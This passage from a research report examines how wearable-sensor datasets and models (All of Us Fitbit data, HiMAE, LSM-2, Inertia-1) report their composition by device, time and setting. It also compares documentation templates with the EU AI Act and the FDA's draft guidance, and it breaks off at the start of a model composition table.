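An earlier study of All of Us, *Daily Step Counts Before and After the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Desine, Master and colleagues, 2023), avoided the problem by following the same people. It analysed 5,443 participants with at least six months of Fitbit data both before and after the pandemic began, all of whom were using a Fitbit before the programme gave any away. They did walk less after the pandemic began, with their median falling from 7,808 steps a day in the period up to January 2020 to 7,089 between June 2020 and December 2021. The researchers also used the earlier data to predict what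 would have happened without the pandemic, and estimated a loss of 575 steps a day.

The evidence for remote work is weaker. *Temporal patterns of everyday movement while working from home* (2026) reports that app users in Sweden took 16% fewer steps after the country recommended working from home in March 2020. That fits the explanation, but the pandemic was also changing people's lives at the time, and the comparison does not separate its effects from those of the recommendation. It also does not show whether remote work was still keeping steps low in 2023.

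A real change in behaviour is well supported for 2021. It is still the better explanation of the main figure for 2022 and 2023, because the new mix would tend to hide a decline in that figure.

### Season and the pandemic year

In most years, the All of Us participants walked more in spring and summer than in winter. Monthly steps varied by about 10% either side of a person's usual level. Someone who usually takes 6,454 steps would take roughly 7,100 at the peak and 5,800 at the lowest point. This difference of about 1,300 steps is larger than the gap between owners and recipients. Sleep varied by only about 2%, or eight minutes a night, and was longest in winter.

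A model trained only on summer data would treat ordinary winter behaviour as unusual. Suppose an app sends a health alert when a person's steps fall 15% below their summer baseline. A healthy person with a typical seasonal pattern might go from 10% above their usual level in summer to 10% below it in winter. That is an 18% drop, so they would get an alert every winter. Seasonal change would interfere less with detecting a larger drop. Patten and colleagues found that the steps of 61 people who had broken a leg fell to 40% below baseline about a month after the injury.

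In 2020, steps kept falling through March and April, when they normally rise, and sleep became longer. A model trained only on that year would learn that people walk less and sleep more as spring begins. Its baseline for activity would also be too low for many people, so it might miss a real decline in someone who later became ill. A dataset collected every spring, like the GLOBEM data on students, could show that 2020 was unusual, but a model trained on it would not learn what happens in winter.

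These errors would not affect everyone equally. Desine and colleagues found larger falls in steps among younger people, people in the Northeast and people in more deprived areas. The device may also matter. *Longitudinal Analysis of Variations in Daily Step Counts* (2026) followed 362 people in Qatar, of whom 47% used a pedometer and 53% a phone app. Daily steps fell by 689 to 1,013 after each round of restrictions, but the pattern over time differed between the two kinds of device. Participants chose how to track their steps, so the difference could come from the devices, their users, or when people carried them.

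### What issuing devices fixed

Free Fitbits made the people in the Fitbit data more like All of Us participants as a whole. In *11 million days of longitudinal Fitbit data reveal novel future health insights*, Fulda, Waxse and colleagues (2026) compared 29,303 people who had both Fitbit data and health records with all 351,212 participants who had health records. The income row in this table excludes people who preferred not to answer.

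| | Owners | Recipients | All with health records |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 83.1% | 59.4% | 55.9% |
| Black | 4.8% | 10.4% | 16.5% |
| Hispanic | 3.3% | 8.9% | 15.2% |
| Female | 72.0% | 66.2% | 62.4% |
| Annual income under $35,000 | 13.4% | 33.2% | 38.0% |

The recipients are closer to the whole programme than the owners are. The gap in income is about four fifths smaller, but the gaps in the shares of Black and Hispanic people are only about half smaller. Cost was clearly one barrier, but removing it did not fully close these gaps.

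Some people who agreed to take a Fitbit never supplied any data. According to Master and colleagues, 40,776 people consented to WEAR, but only 72% had shared Fitbit data. Some of the others had problems with their orders, and some never wore or synced the device. In *Characterizing Non-Sharing with Provisioned Wearables in the All of Us Research Program*, Song and Ogungbe looked only at people with a free device on record and found that 17% had never shared step data from it. Sharing was less likely among women, Black and Hispanic adults, people with incomes above $50,000 and people who had already shared data from their own devices.

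Recipients also have shorter records. In the sample studied by Fulda and colleagues, 79.1% of owners had at least a year of data, but only 18.6% of recipients did. Much of this difference is due to late recruitment, since nobody who joined in 2023 could have had a full year of data by that September. Requiring a year of data reduces recipients' share of the sample from 54% to 22%.

This could affect the study's main finding, that steps averaged over a year are more strongly linked to disease than steps from one day. The two analyses must cover different people, because follow-up in the one-year analysis began a year later but was longer (a median of 3.4 years against 1.9). Fulda and colleagues adjusted for whether people were owners or recipients, which should remove part of the problem.

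Other researchers using the data have described their samples without mentioning the free devices. *Association of genetic risk and physical activity with incident type 2 diabetes* (2026) describes its All of Us participants as people who "owned a Fitbit device", and excludes anyone who wore it for less than six months. That rule would remove nearly everyone who joined during the large recruitment drive of 2023. A reader would not know that the rule had removed many people who received their devices from the programme.

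The WEAR table does not fully separate owners from recipients, because some people were both. About 29,500 people who consented to WEAR have Fitbit data, but Patten and colleagues count only 25,072 recipients. Most of the others probably had Fitbit data from before WEAR began, so they counted as owners under the paper's rule. Labeling each recording instead of each person would handle these cases better.

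The *2025Q4R6 v9 Data Characterization Report*, by Tang, Samarakoon and colleagues, describes the newest release of the data, which came out in the summer of 2026. The release includes 747,028 people and has 16.6% more Fitbit participants than the previous one. The share of WEAR participants who supplied Fitbit data rose to 76%. Tang and colleagues still warn that the participants may not represent the US population.

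In the previous release, the people with Fitbit data were older, more often female and more highly educated than the country as a whole. Patten and colleagues recommend reweighting for detailed comparisons with the general population. WEAR required a smartphone or tablet, and reweighting cannot make up for the absence of people who had neither.

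## How often are the proportions reported?

No review appears to count how often papers report the shares of a sensing dataset by device, collection time and context. Reviews do count how often researchers compare results by sex, age or other personal attributes, and audits count how often they state the collection period. The only evidence on device shares comes from individual papers.

### Reviews of mobile and wearable research

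Yfantidou, Constantinides and colleagues (2023), in *(Un)fair devices*, reviewed papers published from 2018 to 2022 in IMWUT, a leading journal on mobile and wearable computing. A 2026 version extends the review to 2025. The researchers searched for papers that combined terms for mobile devices, machine learning and fairness, and found 957, about 58% of everything the journal published. Only 89 of these measured whether a system worked differently for different groups of people. That is 9% of the papers found and 5% of all the papers in the journal.

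A search like this misses any paper that gives results by sex but uses none of the search terms. To check for such papers, the researchers read all 56 papers in one issue, and the search had found all seven that qualified. The rate was no better in five other journals and conferences, where 12 of the 514 papers from 2022 (2%) qualified.

Yfantidou, Constantinides and colleagues (2023), in *The State of Algorithmic Fairness in Mobile Human-Computer Interaction*, applied the same method to MobileHCI, a conference on how people use mobile devices. Fourteen papers qualified, which is 16% of the 90 papers the search found and 5% of the 261 that the conference published from 2017 to 2022. The abstract gives the impression that the 5% refers to the 90 papers. About half of the 14 were exploratory analyses, which did not have to involve machine learning, so fewer than 5% of the conference's papers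 may have tested a model on different groups.

Both reviews counted personal attributes such as age, sex, race, health and body size, but not device, time or context. A paper that gave accuracy for each of ten watch models would not have qualified unless it also compared groups of people, and a paper could qualify without naming any device. The 5% figure is therefore not an estimate of the share of papers that report composition.

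*(Un)fair devices* reports that two thirds of the 89 papers removed parts of a system to see what changed, compared settings, or fitted models to particular users. Some of these tests varied the type of device, its position, its sampling rate or its operating system. This count doesn't measure how often proportions are reported, because a paper can test two devices without stating how much data came from each.

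The review also classified the 89 papers by setting. About 54% reported laboratory studies, 29% reported studies in everyday life and 8.5% covered both. About three in ten of the laboratory studies found no difference between groups of people, compared with one in twenty of the everyday studies. Yfantidou and colleagues take this as a sign that laboratories can hide bias. The comparison is weak evidence, because one in twenty of the everyday studies is only about one paper and the two kinds of study tested different systems.

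Papers often left out even the attributes the review was about. Fewer than four in ten gave participants' ages, and about one in ten gave their race.

*A systematic review of smartphone-based human activity recognition for health research* (2019) comes closer to covering context by listing, for each of 108 studies, the experimental environment and where on the body people carried the phone. But it doesn't give the share of data from each position, so a trouser pocket that supplied 2% of the recordings would get the same entry as one that supplied 98%.

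### Audits of dataset documentation

Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin (2025), in *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories*, checked 100 popular datasets, 25 from each of four repositories, against a list of yes-or-no questions. They read only the web page from which users download the data. Of the 100 pages, 19 gave the collection period (12 on Kaggle, three on OpenML, three on the UCI repository and one on Hugging Face), while 90 gave the number of examples in the dataset.

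The low figure may partly reflect the design of the repositories. Rondina and colleagues found that many items were almost always present where the site had a field for them and absent where it did not. For example, links to papers using the dataset appeared for 92% of Hugging Face datasets and all UCI datasets, but for none on the other two sites.

A newer audit, *CroissantMiner* (Arda, Yavuz and colleagues, 2026), found a similar rate in research papers. It covered 602 papers that describe datasets, most of them popular ones on Hugging Face. A language model filled in 30 fields about each dataset, and people checked its answers for 102 of the papers. Of the checked papers, 26% gave the collection period, compared with 21% of the rest. Only 13% and 5%, respectively, explained how they handled missing data, which matters for sensors because gaps in the recordings can change every share.

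The 30 fields come from Croissant, a standard machine-readable format for describing datasets. None of them is for the recording device, so the audit could not count how often it was reported.

Both audits covered datasets of all kinds, including text and photographs, so the rate for sensing datasets could be higher or lower. They also accepted any statement of the collection period, so a dataset collected "from March 2020 to March 2021" would pass even if nine tenths of its recordings came from one month.

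*Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, Liang and Zou, 2024), another audit, analysed the 24,065 datasets on Hugging Face in March 2023. It is the source of a claim that only about 2% of datasets come with information on responsible use. Only 30.9% of the datasets it analysed had a dataset card (a page describing the data) with any text on it. Hugging Face's suggested layout for the card includes a section on social impact, biases and other limitations, where a publisher might warn that most recordings came from one device.

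This section makes up 2.1% of the words in the 100 most downloaded cards. In their discussion, Yang and colleagues give about 2% as the share of cards that have the section, but 86 of those 100 cards had all five suggested sections, including this one. An appendix puts the share at 8% for Hugging Face cards in general and 2% for a comparison set on GitHub. If the 8% refers to cards with some text, about 2.5% of all the datasets on Hugging Face had the section.

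This figure is weak evidence of how often cards report composition, because a card can list biases without giving any shares, or give shares in another section. Hugging Face also held mostly text datasets at the time.

### HiMAE: a chart without numbers

Several companies have pretrained large models on wearable recordings that outsiders cannot inspect, so the paper about each model is often the only public source on what the data contain.

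In *HiMAE*, Lee, Tanade and colleagues (2025) describe a Samsung model small enough to run on a watch. They pretrained it on about 80,000 hours of pulse recordings from optical sensors, collected from 47,644 people, an average of 1.7 hours each. The participants used seven devices in seven studies and were in the United States, South Korea, Brazil and Bangladesh.

An appendix includes a bar chart of the number of participants for each watch model. The text names the Galaxy Watch Active 2, Galaxy Watch 3 and Galaxy Watch Active as the main sources and notes that older models such as the Gear S3 had fewer users, but it gives no figures. The chart has a logarithmic axis, on which each equal step upwards multiplies the number of people instead of adding to it. This invented example shows the effect on four watch models:

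| Watch model | Participants | Share of participants | Height of bar | Share of total bar height |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20,000 | 78.3% | 4.30 | 34.7% |
| B | 5,000 | 19.6% | 3.70 | 29.8% |
| C | 500 | 2.0% | 2.70 | 21.8% |
| D | 50 | 0.2% | 1.70 | 13.7% |

Each bar's height is the base-10 logarithm of the number of participants. Model A has 400 times as many participants as model D, but its bar is only 2.5 times as tall. That ratio also depends on where the axis begins. If it began at 10 instead of 1, every bar would be one unit shorter and A's would be 4.7 times as tall as D's.

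A careful reader can use the axis labels to convert bar heights back into numbers, but a small misreading causes the largest errors for the largest groups. Misjudging the top of A's bar by a twentieth of the distance between the 10,000 and 100,000 marks changes the result by about 2,400 people, almost five times the number who used model C.

Lee and colleagues sensibly chose the logarithmic axis to show a wide range of values, since D's bar would be too short to see on an ordinary axis. They could have kept this axis and still given readers the shares by printing the number above each bar.

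The chart also has a bar labelled "NA" for participants whose device is unknown. The missing information widens the possible range of each watch model's share. If 10% of participants were in this group and 5% had a certain model on record, that model's true share could be between 5% and 15%. The published figures for All of Us, by contrast, give the exact percentage of people who lack device information (10.4%).

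Even with exact numbers, the chart of participants by device would not show how much data came from each watch. Another chart, also logarithmic, gives the number of ten-second segments from each study, but no table combines the two breakdowns. If the largest study used mainly one watch, that watch could account for the largest share of the training data without having the most participants.

The paper is even vaguer about collection time, saying only that the recordings come from "many years". The setting is clearer, because all seven studies took place in everyday life. However, the researchers rejected segments with bursts of motion or an unsteady rhythm, so the remaining data probably contain more rest than the participants' days did. This filter could also remove recordings from people with irregular heartbeats, and it may reject more data from some watches than from others.

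Most demographic information is also missing, so readers can't check whether, for example, people with the newest watch were younger than the rest. Such a link is plausible given how much phone and watch owners differ elsewhere.

The paper is more precise about the smaller, labelled datasets that the researchers used for testing. For high blood pressure, it gives enough figures to build a joint table of setting and label:

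| | High blood pressure | Normal blood pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 646 | 3,595 |
| Everyday life | 3,543 | 5,001 |

The paper's tables do not specify whether the cases are people or ten-second segments, but 15% of the laboratory cases have high blood pressure, compared with 41% of the everyday ones. If a developer combined the two sets, a model could reach an AUROC of 0.63 by recognising the setting alone. Lee and colleagues avoid this by treating the two settings as separate tasks. Readers can spot the risk only because the paper reports figures for each setting.

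### LSM-2: totals that do not agree

*LSM-2* (Xu, Narayanswamy and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google model pretrained on 40 million hours of data from fitness trackers and smartwatches. A chart shows the count for each type of tracker, but the text does not give the figures. The researchers argue that training on many devices made the model robust across them. Only separate results for each tracker could establish this, not the mix of training devices.

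Sex and age are much better documented than in HiMAE, with sex unspecified for 0.1% of the 60,440 people and age for 0.3%. The table gives both counts and percentages, so readers can identify an error in it. It lists 37,352 men as 68.1% of the total, but they are 61.8%. From the percentages alone, a reader could tell that the column added up to more than 100%, but not which figure was wrong.

The paper says data were collected from 1 March to 1 May 2024. For most participants in the northern hemisphere, the training data would therefore cover part of one spring and no summer or autumn. But the collection period is only 62 days long, and the paper reports that one person contributed 93 days of data. Either the dates or the 93-day figure must be wrong, or they describe different versions of the data.

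The total amount of data is also unclear. The paper gives a total of 40 million hours, but it also reports 3,581,748 person-days, which would be 86 million hours, and 1.6 million daily records, which would be about 38 million hours. The researchers discarded days with more than 80% of the data missing, so the larger figure may come from before this step and the smaller one from after it. If people wore some trackers less consistently than others, discarding those days would have changed the device shares, and the chart could show the shares from either before or after.

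### Inertia-1: shares by survey instead of device

Public data make some of these shares easier to find. In *Inertia-1* (July 2026), Xu, Anand and colleagues studied how to pretrain models on movement data. Their training data came from two large health surveys whose participants wore a wrist monitor for a week. NHANES, an American survey, supplied 2.47 million hours from 14,688 people, and UK Biobank supplied 15.7 million hours from about 100,000. UK Biobank therefore accounts for 86% of the hours.

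UK Biobank's 86% share of the hours is misleading for most of the experiments, which used only NHANES for pretraining. The researchers added UK Biobank when they studied the effect of more data. Even in those experiments, hours are a poor measure of how much detail each survey contributes. The NHANES recordings have 20 readings a second in three directions, or 60 numbers a second, while the version of UK Biobank available to the researchers has one number every five seconds. As stored, UK Biobank therefore supplies only about 2% of the numbers, although reducing NHANES to the same resolution would remove most of this difference. Some UK Biobank hours also contain averages instead of recordings, to fill the gaps when someone took the monitor off.

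The paper describes the device in both surveys only as "a physical activity monitor". It dates the NHANES data to 2011–2014 but gives no years for UK Biobank. Readers may be able to find the missing details in the surveys' documentation, which is an advantage over company data.

Xu and colleagues also compare Inertia-1 with seven earlier studies of movement data. Their table gives the number of people, hours and datasets in each study and uses ticks to mark which sensors and body positions it covered. A tick shows that a study included chest recordings, for example, but not what share of its data they made up.

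### What three papers can show

The table compares what the three papers report about their pretraining data.

| | HiMAE | LSM-2 | Inertia-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device | Chart of participants per watch, logarithmic axis | Chart of counts per tracker | "A physical activity monitor" |
| Period | "Many years" | 1 March to 1 May 2024 | 2011–2014 for NHANES; no years for UK Biobank |
| Setting | Everyday life, four countries | Everyday life | Everyday life, one week per person |
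| Main units | Hours, people, segments | Hours, people, person-days | Hours, people |
| Main gaps | Some devices, most demographics, dates | Figures for each tracker, which days the chart covers | Monitor models, UK Biobank years |

None of the three papers states the share of its data that comes from each device. Three papers are too few to show that such reporting is rare. Even if they were a random sample of papers on large sensing models, finding none in three would be compatible with a true rate as high as 63%, the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval. They are also prominent papers about unusually large datasets, so they are not a random sample.

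Papers sometimes leave out the exact numbers even when the data is available. HiMAE and LSM-2 include charts that must have been drawn from a count for each device, so both papers could have printed the numbers with little extra work.

Other papers give more detail. For example, the paper on the skin-conductance model UME describes each of its datasets in enough detail for readers to calculate the device shares.

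## What do documentation standards and regulators ask for?

Templates for describing datasets usually ask which devices the researchers used and when, but seldom how much of the data came from each. The clearest exception is non-binding draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which asks makers of AI medical products for the distribution of their data across recording equipment. The European Union's AI Act will bind providers of some AI systems from December 2027, but its article on data does not mention recording devices.

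The wording of a documentation question affects how much readers learn about a dataset. Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 coughs, 900 recorded on phone A and 100 on phone B. "A and B" is a complete answer to a question about which phones the researchers used, but a question about how much data came from each requires the shares, 90% and 10%. Only a table of coughs by both phone and health status would show that 95% of phone B's coughs came from ill people, compared with 45% of phone A's, so a model could detect illness partly by identifying the phone.

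### Datasheets and Healthsheet

*Datasheets for Datasets*, which Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in 2018, lists questions for a dataset's creators to answer. Other researchers have since adapted the idea, for example in Google's Data Cards. The original questions cover how the data was collected, such as by a sensor, and over what period. One is about the number of items "of each type, if appropriate", but "type" there means a kind of item, such as images or people, so a creator could answer it fully without counting anything by device.

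Rostamzadeh, Mincu and colleagues (2022), in *Healthsheet*, adapted the questions for health data. They interviewed 21 experts, including clinicians, lawyers and machine-learning researchers, and tried the form on three public datasets. Clinicians were the main group to raise the calibration of devices and the choice of recording sites, while machine-learning researchers were more concerned with the composition of the data and its successive versions. The form goes further than its predecessor on sensors, and asks for:

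- the make and model of any scanner, heart-rate device or smartphone that recorded the data;
- the number and diversity of devices and recording sites, and any changes in the data over time;
- whether users have labels for these factors, so that they can set a model harder tests;
- whether, for example, the researchers recorded healthy patients on one device and ill patients on another.

It asks for shares only of demographic groups, such as women or people of a certain ethnicity. The number and diversity of devices are a poor substitute for the share of data from each device type. One dataset from five phone models could have 20% of its recordings from each, while another could have 96% from one model and 1% from each of the others. The entropy measure of coverage is 1.61 for the first dataset, the maximum for five groups, and 0.22 for the second.

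The question about labels may do the most good, since users with a device label on every recording can make whatever table they need.

The last question in the list comes closest to asking for a joint table, but it does not ask for counts. Researchers could truthfully answer that they used both phones for both groups even if 95% of the recordings from ill people came from one phone and 95% of those from healthy people came from the other.

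Rostamzadeh and colleagues filled in the form for MIMIC-III, a database of medical records, including heart rate and blood pressure measurements, from 46,520 intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital. They could not find an answer to the question about devices, but elsewhere in the form they name the two hospital information systems that supplied the data, CareVue and MetaVision, and give model numbers for CareVue. A reader has to work out what equipment was used from answers about versions, changes over time and methods of collection.

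The same form lists patients' sex and ethnicity as percentages, such as 44.1% female and 9.4% Black, presumably because that question calls for a distribution. The form has no question about how many patients each information system covered, and the answers do not include it. This is only one dataset, but it fits Rondina and colleagues' finding that publishers tend to supply the information a website has a field for.

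MIMIC-III also shows why someone might want a breakdown by equipment and time together. The data run from 2001 to 2012, and the hospital moved from CareVue to MetaVision in 2008, so each system covers a mostly separate period. If a model did worse on the MetaVision records, the cause could be the new software or a change in patients and treatments after 2008. Users cannot use exact dates to tell which, because the publishers shifted them to protect patients' identities.

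Healthsheet also asks, as the original datasheet does, whether the dataset is a representative sample of a larger set and how its creators checked. This is better than calling a dataset representative without saying of what, but the larger set may not be the population on which someone will use a model. Rostamzadeh and colleagues answer that MIMIC-III should represent intensive care records but may not represent those from other wards.

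Using either questionnaire is voluntary, and far more researchers have cited the original than have completed one.

### Standards that describe each recording

A machine-readable standard specifies where each piece of information goes so that software can find it. Croissant, the format used in the audit by Arda and colleagues, is one such standard. A publisher could fill in all 30 audited fields, including the collection period, without naming any sensors.

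Other standards attach details to individual files. Caufield, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Standards in the Preparation of Biomedical Research Metadata*, surveyed the ones in use at Bridge2AI, an American programme that prepares biomedical data for machine learning. Its working group met from July 2024 to January 2025 and chose to list current practice rather than prescribe a standard. Three of the programme's four projects rely heavily on sensors:

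| Project | Data | Some of the formats in use |
|---|---|---|
| CHoRUS | Intensive-care records, heart traces and images from 15 medical centres | OMOP for records, WFDB for waveforms, DICOM for images |
| Voice as a Biomarker of Health | More than 16,000 recordings from 442 people, made through a phone app | WAV for sound, with a separate file of key details for every recording |
| AI-READI | 13 kinds of measurement from over 1,000 people, for research on type 2 diabetes | DICOM for eye scans, Open mHealth for wearables |

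Such formats can support a better account of a dataset's composition than a questionnaire can. A DICOM image file, for example, has fields for the scanner's manufacturer and model. If a hospital has filled them in, a short program can count the images from each scanner, either in total or for a given diagnosis. Later users can therefore make tables that nobody planned for when the data were collected.

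However, the formats do not require anyone to count how often each value occurs. CHoRUS automatically checks whether its data follow the rules, are complete and are plausible. A completeness check might find that 98% of recordings list a device model, but the result would be the same whether they came from fifty models or one. Caufield and colleagues include "degree of characterization" in the programme's criteria for AI-ready data, but a dataset can have detailed descriptions of its files without a count of each kind.

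To work out each phone's share of participants as well as its share of recordings, users also need a participant identifier in every file, because one person can contribute many recordings. The voice project averages about 36 per person.

### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act puts the strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. These are systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as emotion recognition, or AI in products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. Article 10 covers the data for these systems.

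The amended text in the European Commission's *Article 10* requires training, validation and test data to be relevant and "sufficiently representative" for the system's intended purpose. The data must also have "appropriate statistical properties", including, where applicable, for the people on whom the system is meant to be used. They must take account of the "geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" in which the system will operate, as far as its intended purpose requires.

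The article ties the data to an intended purpose, which determines the target population the data must be "representative" of. Data for a fall detector, for example, need to suit the homes or hospital wards where it will be used. Providers must also identify gaps in the data that prevent them from complying. The article does not ask for a composition report, but it may lead companies to produce one internally, because they probably could not meet either requirement without counting the data they have.

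The article lets providers decide what to count. It mentions people and settings but not recording devices or dates, and it sets no unit or threshold. It also doesn't specify whether "representative" data should match the population's proportions or include every group in sufficient numbers.

Providers may meet the requirements with a combination of datasets. This makes gaps easier to fill, for example by adding a watch dataset to a phone dataset, but it can create confounding. If all the ill people come from a hospital dataset recorded on one device, and all the healthy people from a consumer dataset recorded on another, the combined data could have the right share of each device and each diagnosis. A model could still separate ill from healthy people perfectly by recognising the device.

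Article 10 also requires providers to examine their data for biases that are likely to affect health and safety. This might catch the problem, since basing a diagnosis on the phone would presumably count as such a bias. A joint table of device and diagnosis would be an obvious way to look for it, but the article does not mention one.

The law requires data to be free of errors only "to the best extent possible", and to take the setting into account only as far as the intended purpose requires. Both limits are missing from the summary that the European Commission prints above the article, under which data must be free of errors and reflect the characteristics of the setting, but the summary has no legal force.

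Providers must also draw up technical documentation for the authorities. The European Commission's *Annex 4* lists what it must contain, including, where relevant, datasheets with a general description of the training data and their provenance, scope and main characteristics. A regulator could reasonably regard the mix of devices as a main characteristic of a sensing dataset, but a provider could describe the data without giving percentages. Because the documentation is for the authorities, any shares it contains may never reach the system's users or the researchers who study it.

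These requirements do not apply yet. According to *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe, the sections containing Article 10 will apply to the uses in Annex III from 2 December 2027 and to AI in the products in Annex I from 2 August 2028. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, gives the late arrival of technical standards as one reason compliance had become harder than expected.

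Those standards could eventually settle much of what Article 10 leaves open. A company that follows a "harmonised" standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the law. According to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for the texts in May 2023, and they missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on how companies manage quality. The rest were still in development, including prEN 18284, the draft on the quality and governance of datasets.

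The amendments could also limit how Article 10 applies to some products. The Commission may limit a requirement of the AI Act where an existing product law protects people at least as well. The European Union specifies that this must not lower the level of protection. Any effect on the rules on data depends on decisions the Commission has yet to make.

Another amendment makes it easier to produce tables that include sensitive attributes. Checking whether one watch supplied most of the recordings from people of a certain ethnicity, for example, requires processing data on ethnicity, which EU privacy law restricts. The amended Act permits this for detecting and correcting bias, in exceptional cases, where strictly necessary and subject to safeguards. The permission used to cover only providers of high-risk systems, and now extends to the organisations that use them and to other AI systems.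 Counting recordings by watch model alone does not require this permission, which concerns special categories of personal data, such as ethnicity and health.

### The FDA's draft guidance

The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) advises companies that want to sell AI medical products in the United States. It covers data in the labelling for users, the account of data management for the agency's reviewers, and the plan for the product's validation study.

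The draft recommends that the labelling include the sources of the training data, the study sites, the sample size and the demographic distributions. The list for test data is similar but leaves out demographics. Neither list includes the distribution of recording equipment. The draft does recommend that the labelling describe how well the product performs for important groups, and it considers a breakdown by data collection equipment generally appropriate. It also recommends confidence intervals for all performance figures.

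Those results may be more useful than the shares to a hospital choosing a product, because the hospital can combine them with its own mix of equipment to estimate the accuracy to expect. It could also tell from wide intervals that the company had tested few recordings from a device, as long as the intervals account for repeated recordings from the same people. The draft lists repeated recordings among the study design details to include.

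The section on data management asks for much more, and it covers both training and test data. It recommends that companies provide:

- the names of the sites and the period of collection;
- the rules for excluding data and the treatment of missing data;
- the equipment and conditions of recording, including what patients were doing, such as resting, standing or walking;
- "a characterization of the distribution of data along important covariates";
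- separate results for groups defined by those covariates.

The draft specifies that important covariates (measured characteristics) include the equipment and conditions of recording. A company with a heart monitor for watches would therefore report what share of its data came from each watch model, and what share came from people at rest, standing and walking. Posture can affect accuracy. In Liu and colleagues' tests of matching pulse signals, accuracy was 2.6 points lower when people stood than when they sat.

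The draft asks for less detail on collection time. It asks for the period in which a company acquired the data, but does not list the date among the characteristics whose distribution the company should report. A company could choose to treat the season or year as an important covariate, but otherwise reviewers would see only the start and end dates.

The draft suggests that three or more geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate for clinical validation. Its request for distributions also covers each site's share, because it lists the sites that supplied the test data among the relevant characteristics.

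Under the draft, companies that lack some of this information should explain why and justify using the data without it. They should also explain why any existing database they used was appropriate. The draft does not cover publishers of research datasets, but its recommendations could put indirect pressure on them. If a dataset named the device behind each recording, a company using it would not have to justify missing device information.

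The validation section asks for the baseline distributions of the study population and of other important factors, such as disease status, recording equipment and equipment settings. It also recommends planning separate analyses by equipment, for example by camera brand. A company needs enough data for a statistically sound result in a group only if it makes a specific claim about that group. Otherwise, it should try to include "reasonable numbers" of patients.

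Supporting a performance claim can take much more data than reporting a result. If accuracy on a certain phone is around 70%, measuring it to within 5 percentage points takes about 320 independent recordings, by the same formula as in the earlier examples. A company that claimed its product worked well on that phone might need a test of about that size. A company that made no such claim could report a result from a few dozen people, as long as it was open about the uncertainty.

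#### What the draft does about confounding

In one of the FDA's examples of confounding, the same instrument took all the images of ill patients, so a model could learn to recognise the instrument. The FDA warns that such a link is particularly hard to detect if the validation data contain it too.

Even so, the sections on data management and validation do not call for a table of equipment by diagnosis. A reviewer could therefore miss that a product detects the phone instead of the illness, since neither separate totals for equipment and diagnosis nor the accuracy on each phone would reveal it.

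The draft also offers some indirect protection, because it generally recommends that companies take test data from different sites than the training data. If people at the new sites used either phone regardless of their health, the product would do no better than guessing, and the company would know something was wrong. But if the new sites also recorded ill patients on a hospital phone and healthy volunteers on their own phones, the shortcut would still work, much as it did when Coppock and colleagues tested their COVID-19 model on people from other places.

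#### After a product goes on sale

Companies may also submit a plan for monitoring a product in use. The draft suggests that the plan cover shifts in the input data and changes in the patients. Companies therefore also need a record of the data's original composition, so that they can detect a shift. If 10% of the test recordings came from device B and that share rises to 60% in use, a company that recorded the original figure can see the change before complaints arrive. The FDA does not generally require a monitoring plan for a 510(k), a notification that a product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

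#### Is the guidance final?

The draft dates from 7 January 2025 and was still a draft in October 2026. Taylor (2026) reported that month in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the FDA had made finishing it a top priority for the next 12 months. The final version may differ.

The FDA guidance will not be binding even once it is final. The word "should" in FDA guidance indicates a recommendation, and companies can use another approach if it satisfies the law. They must follow the underlying rules, such as the requirement that labelling contain adequate directions for use. The FDA presents information about a model and its data as one way to meet those rules. It also cites a 2022 law that obliges companies to submit diversity action plans for studies of certain medical products. That law concerns the enrolment of participants and does not require any particular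 mix of recording equipment.

Companies still have a practical reason to follow the recommendations. Reviewers use information about the data to judge whether a product is safe and effective, and a company that omits it may have to supply it later or justify leaving it out.

### Who has to answer

Both the AI Act and the FDA's guidance concern companies that put certain products on the market. Publishing a dataset does not in itself bring a university or company under Article 10 of the Act. Someone who releases a year of smartwatch recordings for research can therefore leave out the device shares without breaching the Act or the guidance. Rostamzadeh and colleagues point out that two privacy laws, the EU's data protection regulation and California's privacy act, concentrate on notice, consent and deletion, and do not necessarily address how researchers document health data.

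The table compares the answers as of December 2026.

| Document | Which devices, dates and settings? | How much data from each? | Joint table? | Whom does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Datasheets for Datasets* | Means and period of collection | By type of item, not by device | No | Nobody |
| Healthsheet | Device models, sites, period, changes over time | Demographic groups only | Asks about links between device and diagnosis, but not for counts | Nobody |
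| Croissant, the 30 audited fields | Period, but not the device | Not by device | No | Nobody |
| Bridge2AI survey | Lists formats that can hold such details for each file | No | No, but users can build one if the files are labelled | Nobody |
| AI Act, Article 10 and Annex IV | Setting, provenance and main characteristics, with no mention of devices | Not explicitly, though data must have "appropriate statistical properties" | No | Providers of high-risk systems, from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
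| FDA draft, labelling | Data sources and sites | Demographic groups only, plus results by equipment | No | Nobody |
| FDA draft, data management | Equipment, conditions, sites and period | Yes for equipment, conditions and test sites, but not explicitly for dates | No, despite a warning about confounding | Nobody |
| FDA draft, validation | Equipment, settings and disease status | Yes, as baseline distributions | No | Nobody |

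## What should a composition report contain, and what stands in the way?

A composition report should state the number of participants and hours for each device type, collection time and context, give test results for the same groups, and name the target population. The example below, which combines these items, is a synthesis of the evidence and not an existing standard. Neither the FDA's draft guidance nor the EU's AI Act calls for all of them.

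### A model report

In a hypothetical study, researchers recorded 1,000 people's pulses with watches to build a model that detects atrial fibrillation (AF), an irregular heartbeat. They trained the model on data from 700 people and tested it on data from the other 300.

The report starts by defining the target population as people aged 50 and over in one country who wear their own watch in daily life, all year round. The team expects 30% of them to wear watch A with software version 2, 60% watch B and 10% watch C.

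The first table gives the composition. People who updated their software or recorded in both periods appear in both rows, so some participant counts add up to more than the total. Percentages are shares of the hours.

| Attribute | Group | Training people | Training hours | Test people | Test hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | | 700 | 70,000 | 300 | 30,000 |
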